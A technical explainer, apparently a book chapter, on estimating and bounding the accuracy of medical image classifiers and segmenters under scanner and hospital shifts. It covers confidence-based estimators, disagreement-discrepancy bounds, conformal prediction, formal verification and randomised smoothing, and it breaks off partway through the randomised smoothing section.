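A hospital that cannot justify the assumptions behind a proved bound can still estimate accuracy. Several methods take a trained network, some labelled source scans and a batch of unlabelled target scans, and return a predicted accuracy or Dice score. Most are practical for volumes because they use the network's outputs instead of modelling two million voxels, but most do not limit how far the prediction can be from the true value.

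### Thresholded confidence

A classification network converts its final scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the largest is its confidence in its answer. If the probabilities were right, the average confidence on the target scans would equal the accuracy there. Modern networks tend to be overconfident, so developers first calibrate them by rescaling the probabilities until they match the accuracy on labelled source scans. The rescaled probabilities may not match the accuracy on scans from another hospital.

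Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, replaced the average with a count. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), chooses a threshold $t$ so that the share of held-out source scans above it equals the source accuracy. The share of target scans above the same threshold is the predicted target accuracy:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{x\sim S}[s(x)>t] = \mathrm{Acc}_S(h), \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_T = \Pr\nolimits_{x\sim T}[s(x)>t]$$

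Here $s(x)$ is the confidence or a similar score. If the network is right on 540 of 600 source scans, the developer sets $t$ so that 540 of the 600 score above it. If 150 of 200 target scans score above $t$, the predicted accuracy is 75%.

With calibration and an entropy-based score, ATC's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on newer photographs of the ImageNet classes and 2.7 points on satellite images. The estimates were much worse when the target data contained new subtypes of familiar classes, with average errors of 6.6 to 18.3 points on four such benchmarks. A hospital that treats tumour subtypes absent from the training data could have the same problem.

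Garg and colleagues also prove that nobody can determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier without assumptions strong enough to fix the target labels, which is the obstacle behind the impossibility theorems. They illustrate this by comparing covariate shift with a change in prevalence, and the same comparison can be made for the network with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Suppose the network calls a scan diseased whenever a certain spot is visible. Half the source patients are diseased, and the spot appears in 60% of source scans but only 33% of target scans. If only prevalence has changed, 5% of target patients are diseased and accuracy is 71%. Under covariate shift, three-quarters of scans with the spot and one-eighth of those without it still show disease, so accuracy is 83%. The unlabelled scans are identical in the two cases, so average confidence, calibrated at the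 source, would give an estimate of 83% in both.

ATC fails when the network makes errors with high confidence. In the earlier one-feature example, healthy source scans were at −1, diseased ones at +1, and the network's boundary at 0. If a new scanner lowers the feature by 3 in every patient, diseased scans move to −2 and healthy ones to −4. The network then classifies every patient as healthy, and accuracy drops to 50%. But every scan is farther from the boundary than any source scan was, so confidence rises and ATC predicts 100% accuracy.

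### Class-specific confidence for outlines

Segmentation needs a different calibration because nearly all voxels are background. When a lesion fills 0.05% of the running patch, a threshold matched to overall voxel accuracy depends almost entirely on the background. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores*, therefore calibrate each predicted class separately and estimate Dice instead of accuracy. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the network assigns voxel $i$ to the lesion and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat p_i$ be the calibrated probability that the voxel belongs to the lesion. The estimate for one scan is

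$$\widehat{\mathrm{Dice}} = \frac{2\sum_i m_i\,\hat p_i}{\sum_i m_i + \sum_i \hat p_i}$$

This is the usual Dice formula with probabilities in place of the reference outline. If the network marks 1,000 voxels with a probability of 0.8 each, and the probabilities elsewhere add up to 200, the estimate is (2 × 800)/(1,000 + 1,000) = 0.8. The developer adjusts the calibration until the average estimate on labelled source volumes matches their average true Dice, then uses the same calibration on the target scans.

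In the 2022 experiments, a network learned to outline the prostate from 20 MRI volumes, and 10 more were used for calibration. On five datasets from other institutions, a single threshold for all classes gave an average error of 16.7 Dice points out of 100. Using a separate threshold for each class reduced the error to 4.3 points.

A successor called MOVAL averages the calibrated probabilities of three estimators. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, tested it on prostates again and on a harder task, outlining stroke lesions in brain MRI. For the lesions, 88 cases from one scanner supplied the training and calibration data, and 565 cases came from 12 other scanners. The researchers also altered source scans in 83 ways, for example by adding noise. The table gives the average error, in points, of the estimated Dice.

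| Estimator | Prostate, altered scans | Prostate, 5 other datasets | Stroke lesions, altered scans | Stroke lesions, 12 other scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.7 | 18.9 | 23.2 | 51.8 |
| One threshold for all classes | 3.5 | 5.2 | 15.3 | 40.5 |
| Class-specific thresholds | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 28.8 |
| MOVAL | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 25.5 |

MOVAL was accurate enough to be useful for prostates. For stroke lesions, its error was about 2 points with artificial alterations but 25.5 points on real scanners, which would make it hard to tell a good network from a poor one. The paper's overall error of 7.7 points for 3D segmentation averages the four MOVAL figures in the table, so it obscures this failure. One of the individual estimators had a lower error of 16.8 points on the 12 scanners, but a hospital without labels could not have known which one to choose.

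Missed lesions may be part of the reason. Suppose a patient has two lesions of 1,000 voxels each, and the network outlines one perfectly but confidently marks the other as background. The true Dice is 0.67, but the missed lesion adds almost nothing to either sum in the formula, so the estimate is close to 1. Calibration can correct for misses if they are as frequent as in the source data, but it can't detect that they are more common in the target scans.

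A change in labelling practice also makes the estimate wrong. If the target hospital's labels include the rim around a tumour, the true Dice falls to 0.8, but the network's outputs and the estimate stay the same. Li and colleagues therefore list consistent labelling and a comparable patient population as conditions for using MOVAL. They state that they assume its calibration transfers to a new hospital, and recommend a small labelled sample when the shift may be severe.

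### Reverse classification accuracy

An outline can also be checked without using the network's confidence. Valindria, Lavdas and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Classification Accuracy*, start from the idea that a good outline should be good enough to teach from. The network first outlines a new scan $I$, giving the segmentation $M$. A second, simpler model then learns from this one scan, treating $M$ as if an expert had drawn it. The developer applies this reverse classifier to reference scans $J_1,\dots,J_K$ that already have expert outlines $G_1,\dots,G_K$, and takes the best score as the prediction:

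$$\widehat{\mathrm{Dice}}(M) = \max_{1\le k\le K} \mathrm{Dice}\big(F_{I,M}(J_k),\,G_k\big)$$

where $F_{I,M}$ is the reverse classifier. They use the maximum because a model trained on one patient should work only on similar patients. If the network included part of the stomach in the liver, the reverse classifier would tend to repeat the mistake on every reference scan, and even the best score would be low.

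Valindria and colleagues tried three reverse classifiers on multi-organ segmentation: a random forest, a small 3D network, and a method that deforms the new scan to match each reference scan and applies the same deformation to the outline. According to *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, the forest gave accurate predictions and the deformation method even more accurate ones. *Domain Adaptation for MRI Organ Segmentation using Reverse Classification Accuracy* (2018) used the deformation method across a real shift, from one collection of whole-body MRI scans to the UK Biobank, to choose which target scans experts should label. The aim was to reduce the number of scans they needed to label.

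A later alternative trains a network to predict the Dice score directly from a scan and its outline. In Li and colleagues' 2022 prostate tests, such a network had an average error of 5.2 points on artificially altered scans and 19.3 on scans from other institutions, though it was trained on only the 10 calibration volumes.

Reverse classification gives a score for each patient, which helps a hospital find failed outlines. The score is not a lower limit on accuracy, because it is the maximum over the reference scans, and adding scans can only raise it. The method suits organs better than lesions. If the network finds one of two lesions, a reference patient with a single lesion in a similar place might produce a high score. The method also can't detect that the target hospital labels scans differently, because the reference outlines normally follow the source hospital's rules.

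### Disagreement discrepancy

The method closest to a proof comes from Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. They search for a rival labelling rule that is compatible with the source data but would make the network look as bad as possible at the target. The rival, which they call a critic, is a linear classifier that uses the features or final scores of the network $h$. It learns to agree with $h$ on source scans and disagree with it on target scans. For a critic $h'$, the disagreement discrepancy is

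$$\Delta(h,h') = \Pr\nolimits_T[h\neq h'] - \Pr\nolimits_S[h\neq h']$$

If $y^*$ is the true labelling rule, the target error of $h$ is exactly its source error plus $\Delta(h,y^*)$. Nobody can calculate that term without target labels, so the bound replaces it with the value for the critic. With $n_S$ labelled source scans and $n_T$ unlabelled target scans, none of which the critic saw in training, and with confidence $1-\delta$,

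$$R_T(h) \;\le\; \hat R_S(h) + \hat\Delta(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}}$$

Suppose a network has a source error of 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of 600 source scans and 25% of 200 target scans. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the target error is 0.05 + 0.22 + 0.13 = 0.40, so accuracy is at least 0.60.

The bound avoids the main problems of the classical one. It has no $\lambda$, and it considers disagreement only with the installed network instead of with every pair of networks in a class. In exchange, it needs one condition that a hospital cannot check:

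$$\Delta(h,y^*) \le \Delta(h,h')$$

The bound requires the critic to make the network look at least as bad as the true labels would. Rosenfeld and Garg find this condition plausible because the critic is chosen to make the network look bad, whereas the true labels are not. They also point out that, apart from sampling error, the condition is equivalent to the bound itself. Assuming it therefore comes close to assuming the conclusion, and the main evidence for it is how often the bound has held in tests.

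Those tests covered 11 image benchmarks at 99% confidence. The table compares the method with ATC. For ATC, "held" means the predicted error was at least as high as the true error. Domain-adversarial training discourages a network from learning features that reveal which domain an image came from.

| Method | Held, ordinary training | Average gap in points | Held, domain-adversarial training | Average gap in points |
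|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 30% | 6.7 | 18% | 8.4 |
| Critic on the network's final scores | 98.9% | 15.0 | 75% | 9.4 |
| Critic on the network's features | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |

ATC is closer on average but usually too optimistic, so it is unsuitable as a floor. The feature-based critic never failed, but its average gap was 28 points with ordinary training. Domain-adversarial training hides the differences that a critic needs, so Rosenfeld and Garg had expected the bound to fail sometimes afterwards. The bound can also fail if the search for the critic is weak. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that a poorly chosen training loss can underestimate the discrepancy and produce a bound that looks tighter but is false.

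A change in labelling practice can violate the condition. In the earlier example, two hospitals have identical distributions of scans, but their radiologists disagree on 20% of them. Every critic disagrees with the network equally often at both hospitals, so the true discrepancy is 0 and the bound is the source error plus the sampling margin. A network that makes no errors at the first hospital has an error of 20% at the second. With enough scans, the margin falls well below 20%, and the bound is wrong.

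The method's successes also come from tasks fairly distant from volumetric medical imaging. The benchmarks are mainly photographs and satellite images, and the medical one, Camelyon, contains microscope images of lymph nodes. For a 3D classifier, the method could use one list of features per patient, so the size of the volume would not be a serious obstacle. Segmentation would need more work, because the proof applies to counts of right and wrong answers and does not cover Dice.

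### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction comes with a proof, but for a set of answers rather than a single one. It uses $n$ labelled calibration scans that were not used to train the network. Each scan gets a score that is high when the network does badly, such as 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct label. The developer sorts the scores in ascending order and takes the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as a cut-off. For a new scan $x$, the prediction set $C(x)$ contains every label whose score is at most the cut-off. With 99 calibration scans and $\alpha = 0.1$, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

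If the new scan comes from the same distribution as the calibration scans, then

$$\Pr[\,y \in C(x)\,] \ge 1-\alpha$$

This coverage guarantee holds on average over the draw of the calibration scans and the new scan, however inaccurate the network is. For example, a network that gives both diagnoses a probability of 0.5 on every scan will always get a prediction set containing both, so it has 100% coverage even though it is only as accurate as a coin toss.

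Coverage does imply a floor on accuracy when most sets contain a single label. With the score above, a single-label set contains the network's own answer, so that answer is right whenever the set covers the truth. Hence

$$\mathrm{Acc}(h) \ge 1-\alpha-\Pr[\,C(x)\text{ contains more than one label}\,]$$

If $\alpha = 0.05$ and 20% of scans get both diagnoses, average accuracy is at least 0.75. A hospital can count these scans without labels, but it still needs the coverage guarantee to hold for its own patients.

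For outlines, the set is usually a region that should contain the whole structure. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) notes that guaranteeing coverage often leads to severe over-segmentation. Even a modest safety margin adds a lot of volume in three dimensions. Expanding a perfect outline of a spherical 1,000-voxel lesion by two voxels in every direction increases the enclosed volume to about 2,300 voxels. The region still contains the whole lesion, but its Dice score is only 0.60.

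Domain shift breaks the coverage guarantee. Suppose the sets cover 97% of thin-slice scans and 77% of thick-slice ones. Coverage is 95% at the earlier source hospital, where 90% of scans have thin slices, but 81% at the target, where 80% have thick slices. A change in prevalence can have the same effect, because coverage can differ between healthy and diseased patients. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that coverage held on test data from the original distribution but failed after resampling changed the share of each label.

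### Weighted conformal prediction

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani and colleagues, 2019) repairs the promise with density ratios. Each calibration score gets a share of the total weight,

$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

and the cut-off is the score at which the shares, added up from the smallest score, reach $1-\alpha$. If the target has more difficult scans than the source, their scores count for more and the cut-off rises. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the conditions: covariate shift, overlap and the true density ratio.

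The new scan's weight $w(x)$ appears in the denominator but belongs to no calibration score, which can make the result useless. Take 100 calibration scans from the slice example, 90 thin with a weight of 0.22 and 10 thick with a weight of 8. Their weights add up to 100. A new thick-slice scan adds another 8, so the calibration scores account for only 92.6% of the total. Because this is below 95%, the method has to return every label. For the running patch with a shift of 0.01 in every voxel, a typical target patch has a weight of about $10^{45}$ and a typical source patch about $10^{-45}$, so nearly every prediction set would contain every label. The coverage guarantee would still hold, but it would give no useful lower bound on accuracy.

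Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, from 100 scans to about 16 in the slice example. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that this makes the achieved coverage more variable.

Researchers have begun to apply the weighted method to medical segmentation, usually to predict a measurement such as the volume of a structure. *COMPASS* (2025) calculates intervals for such measurements and estimates the weights with a classifier that separates calibration scans from target scans. Its proof assumes that the weights equal the true density ratio, so errors in the classifier can reduce coverage. *Quantifying Volumetric Risk* (2026) works with 3D images, calibrates each class and accounts for the direction of the volume error. These intervals could help a clinician track a tumour's growth, but a correct volume does not guarantee a correct outline, since a region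 of the right size that does not overlap the structure has a Dice score of 0. And because the weights depend only on the images, coverage can fall below the guaranteed level at a hospital that labels the same scans differently, even if every weight is exact.

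## Verifying a network's output around a given scan

Formal verification can, within limits, rule out rare failures, whereas conformal prediction and the accuracy estimates described above cannot, because they depend on samples of scans. It tries to prove the stability guarantee for a single scan introduced earlier, usually for all images in which no voxel differs from that scan by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The proof does not use labels, scans from other patients or probabilities.

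*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) defines a proof method as sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. A guarantee requires soundness. An incomplete verifier can still be useful, but it will return "unknown" for some networks whose answer is in fact stable.

### A network with two neurons

A verifier follows the whole set of images through the network, one layer at a time. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the changes in two voxels, each between −1 and 1 grey level. A small network computes

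$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2,\qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2,\qquad a_i = \max(0, z_i),\qquad s = 2.5 - a_1 - a_2$$

and reports a lesion if the score $s$ is positive. The step from $z_i$ to $a_i$ is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. For the unchanged scan the score is 2.5. Can any permitted change make the lesion disappear?

The method that needs the least computation tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Both $z_1$ and $z_2$ lie between −2 and 2, so $a_1$ and $a_2$ lie between 0 and 2, which gives a lower bound of −1.5 on the score. The result is "unknown". The bound is too pessimistic because the method allows $a_1$ and $a_2$ to both equal 2, which is impossible since $a_1 = 2$ requires $x_2 = 1$ and $a_2 = 2$ requires $x_2 = -1$.

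An exact method splits the problem into cases by which neurons have positive input. Within each case the network is linear, so its lowest score is easy to find.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | $a_1 + a_2$ | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | $2x_1$ | 0.5 |
| On | Off | $x_1 + x_2$ | 0.5 |
| Off | On | $x_1 - x_2$ | 0.5 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 2.5 |

The score is positive in every case, which proves that the network reports a lesion for every permitted change.

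Over-approximation is a compromise that encloses each ReLU in a triangle, given by $a_i \ge 0$, $a_i \ge z_i$ and $a_i \le (z_i+2)/2$, instead of splitting it. Adding the two upper limits gives $a_1 + a_2 \le x_1 + 2 \le 3$, so the score is at least −0.5. This is better than −1.5 but still leaves the answer unknown. The method is sound because the triangle contains every value the ReLU can produce, but the triangle also contains values the ReLU cannot produce. With a smaller tolerance, all three methods prove stability: intervals for changes below about 0.62 grey levels, triangles below 0.83, and the exact method below 1.25.

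### The cost of an exact answer

If $k$ neurons could each be on or off, an exact method may have to check $2^k$ cases. If the first convolution of the 3D U-Net has 32 channels at full resolution, that layer alone has 67 million ReLUs for the patch in the running example.

The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. A benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) shows why it is NP-hard. The benchmark converts logical formulas into small ReLU networks so that a formula has a solution exactly when its network has a counterexample. A verifier that was always fast could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. The verification problem is also in NP, because a counterexample is easy to confirm once we know which neurons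 are on and only a linear problem remains. A particular network may be much easier to verify, since NP-completeness concerns the worst case.

Most leading tools combine over-approximation with splitting, a strategy called branch and bound. In the two-neuron example, the triangle method proves the case where neuron 1 is off, so only the case where it is on needs another split, for a total of three cases instead of four.

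The trade-off already matters for tiny networks. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods on 20 problems, with a limit of 15 minutes for each problem. The problems involve networks with five inputs and 300 neurons that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions.

| Method | Proved | Counterexample found | Unknown | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
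| Over-approximation with star sets | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Exact star sets | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

Over-approximation proved more than the exact method did, and took less than a second per problem on average.

### Star sets and volumes

The star sets in that comparison are a compact way to describe many images at once. A star set consists of an anchor $c$, a list of generators $v_1,\dots,v_m$, and linear constraints on their coefficients:

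$$\Theta = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i v_i \;:\; P\alpha \le q \,\Big\}$$

The anchor is the original scan. Each generator is an image of the same size that represents one kind of change, and the matrix $P$ and vector $q$ limit the amount of each change. In the two-neuron example, each of the two generators raises one voxel by one grey level, and the constraints keep both coefficients between −1 and 1.

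Linear layers are simple, because convolving the whole set only requires convolving the anchor and each generator. At a ReLU, the exact method splits the star set in two for each neuron that could be on or off. The approximate method keeps one set but adds a new coefficient and generator for each such neuron, and uses the triangle to constrain the coefficient. After the last layer, linear programming finds the lowest possible score.

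NNV3, a MATLAB verification toolbox, extends star sets to volumes under the name VolumeStar. The anchor and generators become arrays of height × width × channels × frames. For a CT or MRI scan, slices replace video frames, and there is usually one channel.

Tumlin and colleagues tested VolumeStar on a network that classifies four-frame videos of handwritten MNIST digits. They allowed every pixel in every frame to change by up to 1, 2 or 3 grey levels out of 255, and tested ten videos at each tolerance. NNV3 verified seven of the ten at every tolerance, averaging about 36 seconds per video, and returned "unknown" for the other three because of over-approximation. The researchers describe this as the first certification of its kind for video classifiers with 3D convolutions, and name the number of frames and the volume size as the limits.

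MNIST digits are 28 pixels wide, so four video frames of about that size contain a few thousand pixels, while the CT patch in the running example contains two million voxels. Tumlin and colleagues mention 3D medical networks as a use for VolumeStar but evaluate it only on these videos. Their list of supported layers also omits instance normalisation, which nnU-Net uses by default, and attention, which transformer networks need.

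### Seventeen terabytes for one patch

Allowing every voxel to change independently requires one generator per voxel. The running patch therefore needs 2,097,152 generators, each with 2,097,152 numbers. At four bytes per number, they occupy about 17.6 terabytes, or 275 times the 64 gigabytes of memory in the computer that ran NNV3. After a first convolution with 32 channels, they occupy 563 terabytes.

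At the input, nearly all of these numbers are zero, because each generator changes a single voxel. A program that stores only the nonzero numbers needs tens of megabytes. But this saving shrinks with every layer. One 3 × 3 × 3 convolution spreads a voxel's influence over 27 positions, a second spreads it over 125, and the coarse levels of a U-Net spread it over most of the patch.

Interval methods avoid the problem by storing two numbers for each value in the network, so they need about twice the memory of an ordinary run. They ignore the relationships between values, which makes the intervals wider than necessary, and the excess width builds up with depth. If the absolute weights entering each neuron add up to 3, an interval can triple in width at every layer and be 3.5 billion times as wide after 20 layers.

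Linear bound propagation, the basis of the leading tool α,β-CROWN, can work backwards from one output score to find a linear function of the voxels that never exceeds that score. The function has one coefficient per voxel, which takes about 8 megabytes to store. This suits a classifier that produces one diagnosis, although the method also needs limits for the neurons in between, and its bounds become looser if it calculates those limits with less computation. A network that outlines a structure is harder to verify because every voxel has its own score. At a tenth of a second per backward pass, about two million scores would take 58 hours for one patch.

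Using fewer generators also saves memory, but the proof then covers fewer kinds of change. Sampling needs no generators for the input, but it doesn't prove the result for every change in the set.

### The largest problems in the annual competition

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which the organisers run verification tools on standard problems and comparable hardware. It gives a reasonable picture of what researchers consider worth attempting. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the same maximum sizes as the 2025 edition.

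| Problem | Weights | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, a classifier of photographs | 138 million | Up to 150,528 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million |
| cGAN, an image generator joined to a second network | Up to 68 million | 5 |
| Running example, a 3D U-Net on one patch | Tens of millions | 2,097,152 |

The U-Net's number of weights is therefore within the competition's range, and its input is less than twice the competition's largest. However, no network in the competition is large in both respects and also returns a detailed outline. A problem's inclusion in the list does not mean that a tool solved it, and some of the VGGNet16 problems change only a single pixel.

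Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe six such networks for small photographs. Their certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's answer is correct and the verifier proves it stable. On CIFAR-10, with a tolerance of 2 grey levels out of 255, one network had an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0%. At 8 grey levels, the same design had an ordinary accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%. The ordinary ResNet-50 in the earlier table of error bounds classified about 96% of these photographs correctly. Even for networks trained to be easier to verify, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 problems within the limit of 1,000 seconds each.

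The reliability of a proof also depends on the program that produced it. Verifiers calculate with rounded numbers, and Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that changed the network's answer on one type of hardware but not on another. Under their strictest rules, the second-placed tool in the 2025 competition gave five results that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave none. The organisers eventually want to require tools to supply proofs that others can check. A hospital would need similar proofs before relying on a verifier's result.

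### Scanner changes with few parameters

Some differences between scanners have a simple mathematical form. In MRI, uneven sensitivity of the receiving coils makes one side of an image gradually brighter than the other. This smooth variation is a bias field, and a common model multiplies the brightness at each position $p$ by a polynomial:

$$x'(p) = x(p)\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{20} \alpha_i\,\varphi_i(p)\Big)$$

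The functions $\varphi_i$ are the 20 monomials of degree at most three in the three coordinates. Since the altered image depends linearly on the coefficients $\alpha_i$, these images form a star set with 20 generators, each equal to the scan multiplied by one $\varphi_i$. For the example patch, the generators take up 168 megabytes instead of 17.6 terabytes.

Describing the change with few parameters also lets a proof cover larger changes. If the coordinates run from −1 to 1 and each coefficient can be as large as 0.005, brightness may change by up to 10%. A voxel at grey level 200 could then change by 20 levels, far more than the three levels in the video test. But a proof against bias fields doesn't cover even a tiny amount of independent noise, because noise has a different form.

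Even with few input parameters, each ReLU that could be on or off adds a generator under the approximate method. If 1% of the 67 million ReLUs in the first layer were uncertain in this way, they would add about 670,000 generators. A verifier can reduce the number of uncertain ReLUs by dividing each coefficient's range into smaller pieces. Halving all 20 ranges once creates about a million separate problems, whereas halving the ranges of the four coefficients for a constant and a linear gradient creates only 16.

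One VNN-COMP benchmark is derived from bias-field problems on CIFAR photographs, but neither the 2025 nor the 2026 edition includes a bias-field benchmark for MRI volumes. Another benchmark in both editions uses a generative network that has learned an image change from data. The network takes a handwritten digit and a short code and produces a sheared version of the digit, which a classifier then identifies. The verifier treats the two networks as one and checks every code within a set distance of a central code. A hospital could in principle do the same with a network trained to imitate another scanner. The proof would cover only the images that this network can generate, so someone would still have to show that the real scanner produces no others.

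How the problem is encoded also matters. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a camera moves along or rotates about one axis, so the change has a single parameter. However, the benchmark represents the possible views as a separate interval of values for each pixel, which ignores how the pixels change together. Its examples of permitted movement are 0.01 mm and 0.00025 degrees. Patients' positions in a scanner vary by much more than that.

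### Proving that most changes are harmless

In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) verify the network's output for nearly every change drawn from a chosen distribution, rather than for every change. Their method treats the network as a black box, so the network's size matters much less.

For one image, the method draws 4,000 random changes from the permitted set and runs the network on each altered image. To keep the calculation manageable, it compresses the output scores with principal component analysis, which keeps the main directions of variation, and then encloses them in a convex region. It draws 8,000 more changes and measures how far outside the region each output falls. Conformal prediction converts these distances into a margin that also covers the compression error, and the method enlarges the region by that margin.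 The enlarged region gives an interval for every score at every pixel. A pixel's label is stable if the lowest possible score of its predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

Only one of the 8,000 errors exceeds the cut-off. If more than 0.1% of all changes did so, at least eight of the 8,000 would be expected to, and the chance of seeing one or none would be at most about

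$$e^{-8}(1+8) \approx 0.003$$

Therefore, with 99.7% confidence, at least 99.9% of changes drawn from the distribution produce scores inside the region. This guarantee covers all the pixels at once because each error is the largest across the whole output.

Hashemi and colleagues applied the method to two medical segmentation networks and one for street scenes, using 200 test images from each dataset. The medical images were chest X-rays, in which the network outlines the lungs, and OCTA-500 images of the retina.

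| Dataset | Image size | Weights | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | 512 × 512 | 14.8 million | 5.6 minutes |
| OCTA-500 | 304 × 304 | 5.5 million | 9.8 minutes |
| CamVid street scenes | 720 × 960, three colours | 12.5 million | 18.3 minutes |

Some tests changed the whole image slightly, and others darkened selected bright pixels. On the same computer, with 512 gigabytes of memory, α,β-CROWN and an earlier version of NNV ran out of memory for all three networks. The regions appear to be fairly conservative. In a check on one street scene, about three of a million new samples fell outside the region, although the guarantee allowed one in a thousand. The observed scores covered about half the width of the calculated intervals.

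These results suggest that the probabilistic method could handle volumetric scans. A CamVid image contains 2,073,600 input numbers, almost as many as the patch in the running example, and the output for it is about four times as large as that of a 3D network with one score per voxel. If one run of the U-Net took a tenth of a second, the 12,000 runs for a patch would take 20 minutes, and all 45 patches of a whole-body CT would take about 15 hours.

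The weakness of this guarantee is that it depends on the assumed distribution of changes. Suppose a developer lets each voxel of the example patch change by up to three grey levels and draws every change independently and uniformly. The changes almost cancel out across two million voxels, so the patch's average brightness typically moves by only about 0.001 grey levels. A scanner that brightens every voxel by one level produces an image inside the permitted set, but random sampling would almost never produce anything like it. The network could therefore fail on that scanner's images without violating the guarantee. Ordinary verification over the same set would have to cover the brighter image.

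Sampling the 20 coefficients of a bias field instead would test smooth changes in brightness much better, but the developer has to know which changes to expect. Hashemi and colleagues assume a uniform distribution and leave protection against the worst distribution to future work. An older approach based on added noise protects against every change within a radius, but only for a modified version of the network. In their comparison on another set of street scenes, the older approach left between 7% and 39% of pixels undecided, while their method left less than 0.1%, partly because its guarantee is weaker.

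### Stable answers that are wrong

A verified output can still be wrong, because stability does not depend on the correct label. Hashemi and colleagues, for example, count a pixel as robust when its label stays the same as the network's own prediction, even if that prediction is wrong.

Verification can prove a network correct when someone can write the correct behaviour as a formula. One VNN-COMP benchmark checks safety conditions for control systems across their entire range of states, which is possible because each state consists of two to six numbers with a known meaning. Nobody has a formula for the set of all CT volumes that contain a tumour, so for scans the correct answer has to come from a label.

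If an expert has outlined the original scan, verification does give a floor on the Dice score for that scan and its permitted changes. Suppose the expert and the network each mark 1,000 voxels and agree on 800, for a Dice score of 0.8. The verifier cannot decide 100 of the 800 correct voxels or 300 background voxels that the network rightly left unmarked. In the worst case, the network loses the 100 and adds the 300, which leaves 700 correct voxels out of 1,200 marked:

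$$\mathrm{Dice} \ge \frac{2\times 700}{1{,}200 + 1{,}000} \approx 0.64$$

More than 99.98% of the voxels in the patch are stable, yet the floor is well below 0.8. The percentage of stable pixels, which Hashemi and colleagues report, can therefore be very high for a small lesion even when its outline is not guaranteed.

### Scans from other patients

Verifying scans from labelled source patients can extend the guarantee from one scan to accuracy across a population. Suppose that, for 480 of 600 held-out patients, the network's diagnosis is correct and the verifier proves it stable. Subtracting the Hoeffding margin of 0.05 from this proportion of 0.80 gives, with 95% confidence, an accuracy of at least 0.75 in any domain that consists of source scans altered within the tolerance, as long as their correct labels stay the same. This is a guarantee under domain shift, but it covers only a very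 narrow set of domains.

The verified set may not even include repeat scans of the same patients. Suppose the 255 grey levels span 2,000 Hounsfield units, so a tolerance of three levels is about 24 units, and the noise in each scan has a standard deviation of 20 units. If a patient kept perfectly still for two scans on the same machine, about 40% of the voxels would differ by more than the tolerance, and one such voxel is enough to put the second scan outside the verified set.

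Another patient's scan is much further away, because organs, bones and air occupy different voxels. A tolerance large enough to include it would also include images in which the disease had been added or erased, and a network that gave all of those the same answer would be useless. Verifying more source scans doesn't solve this problem, since each proof covers only images very close to one scan. A hospital could verify each new patient's scan when it arrives, which would identify diagnoses that a small change might overturn. But these checks can happen only after the network is in use, and without labels they can't guarantee a minimum accuracy.

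## Randomised smoothing and certificates for sets of distributions

Randomised smoothing certifies that an answer is stable without analysing the network's layers, so it avoids the memory problems of deterministic verification. Hashemi and colleagues compared their own method with this older noise-based approach, which covers every change up to a certain size. To use it, the hospital has to replace the network's single answer with a majority vote among its answers on noisy copies of each scan. The same idea also gives guarantees of minimum accuracy for whole sets of target domains, which are closer to what the hospital wants than a certificate for one scan.

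### A majority vote over noisy copies

The method measures a change by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all voxels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 could turn one voxel from black to white or alter 100 voxels by 0.1 each.

The procedure from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, has four steps:

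1. Add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every voxel, and run the network on the result.
2. Repeat this many times and take the most common answer.
3. From the share of votes for that answer, calculate a lower limit $p$ on its true probability, at a chosen confidence.
4. If $p$ is above one half, return the answer with the certified radius below. Otherwise, abstain.

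$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

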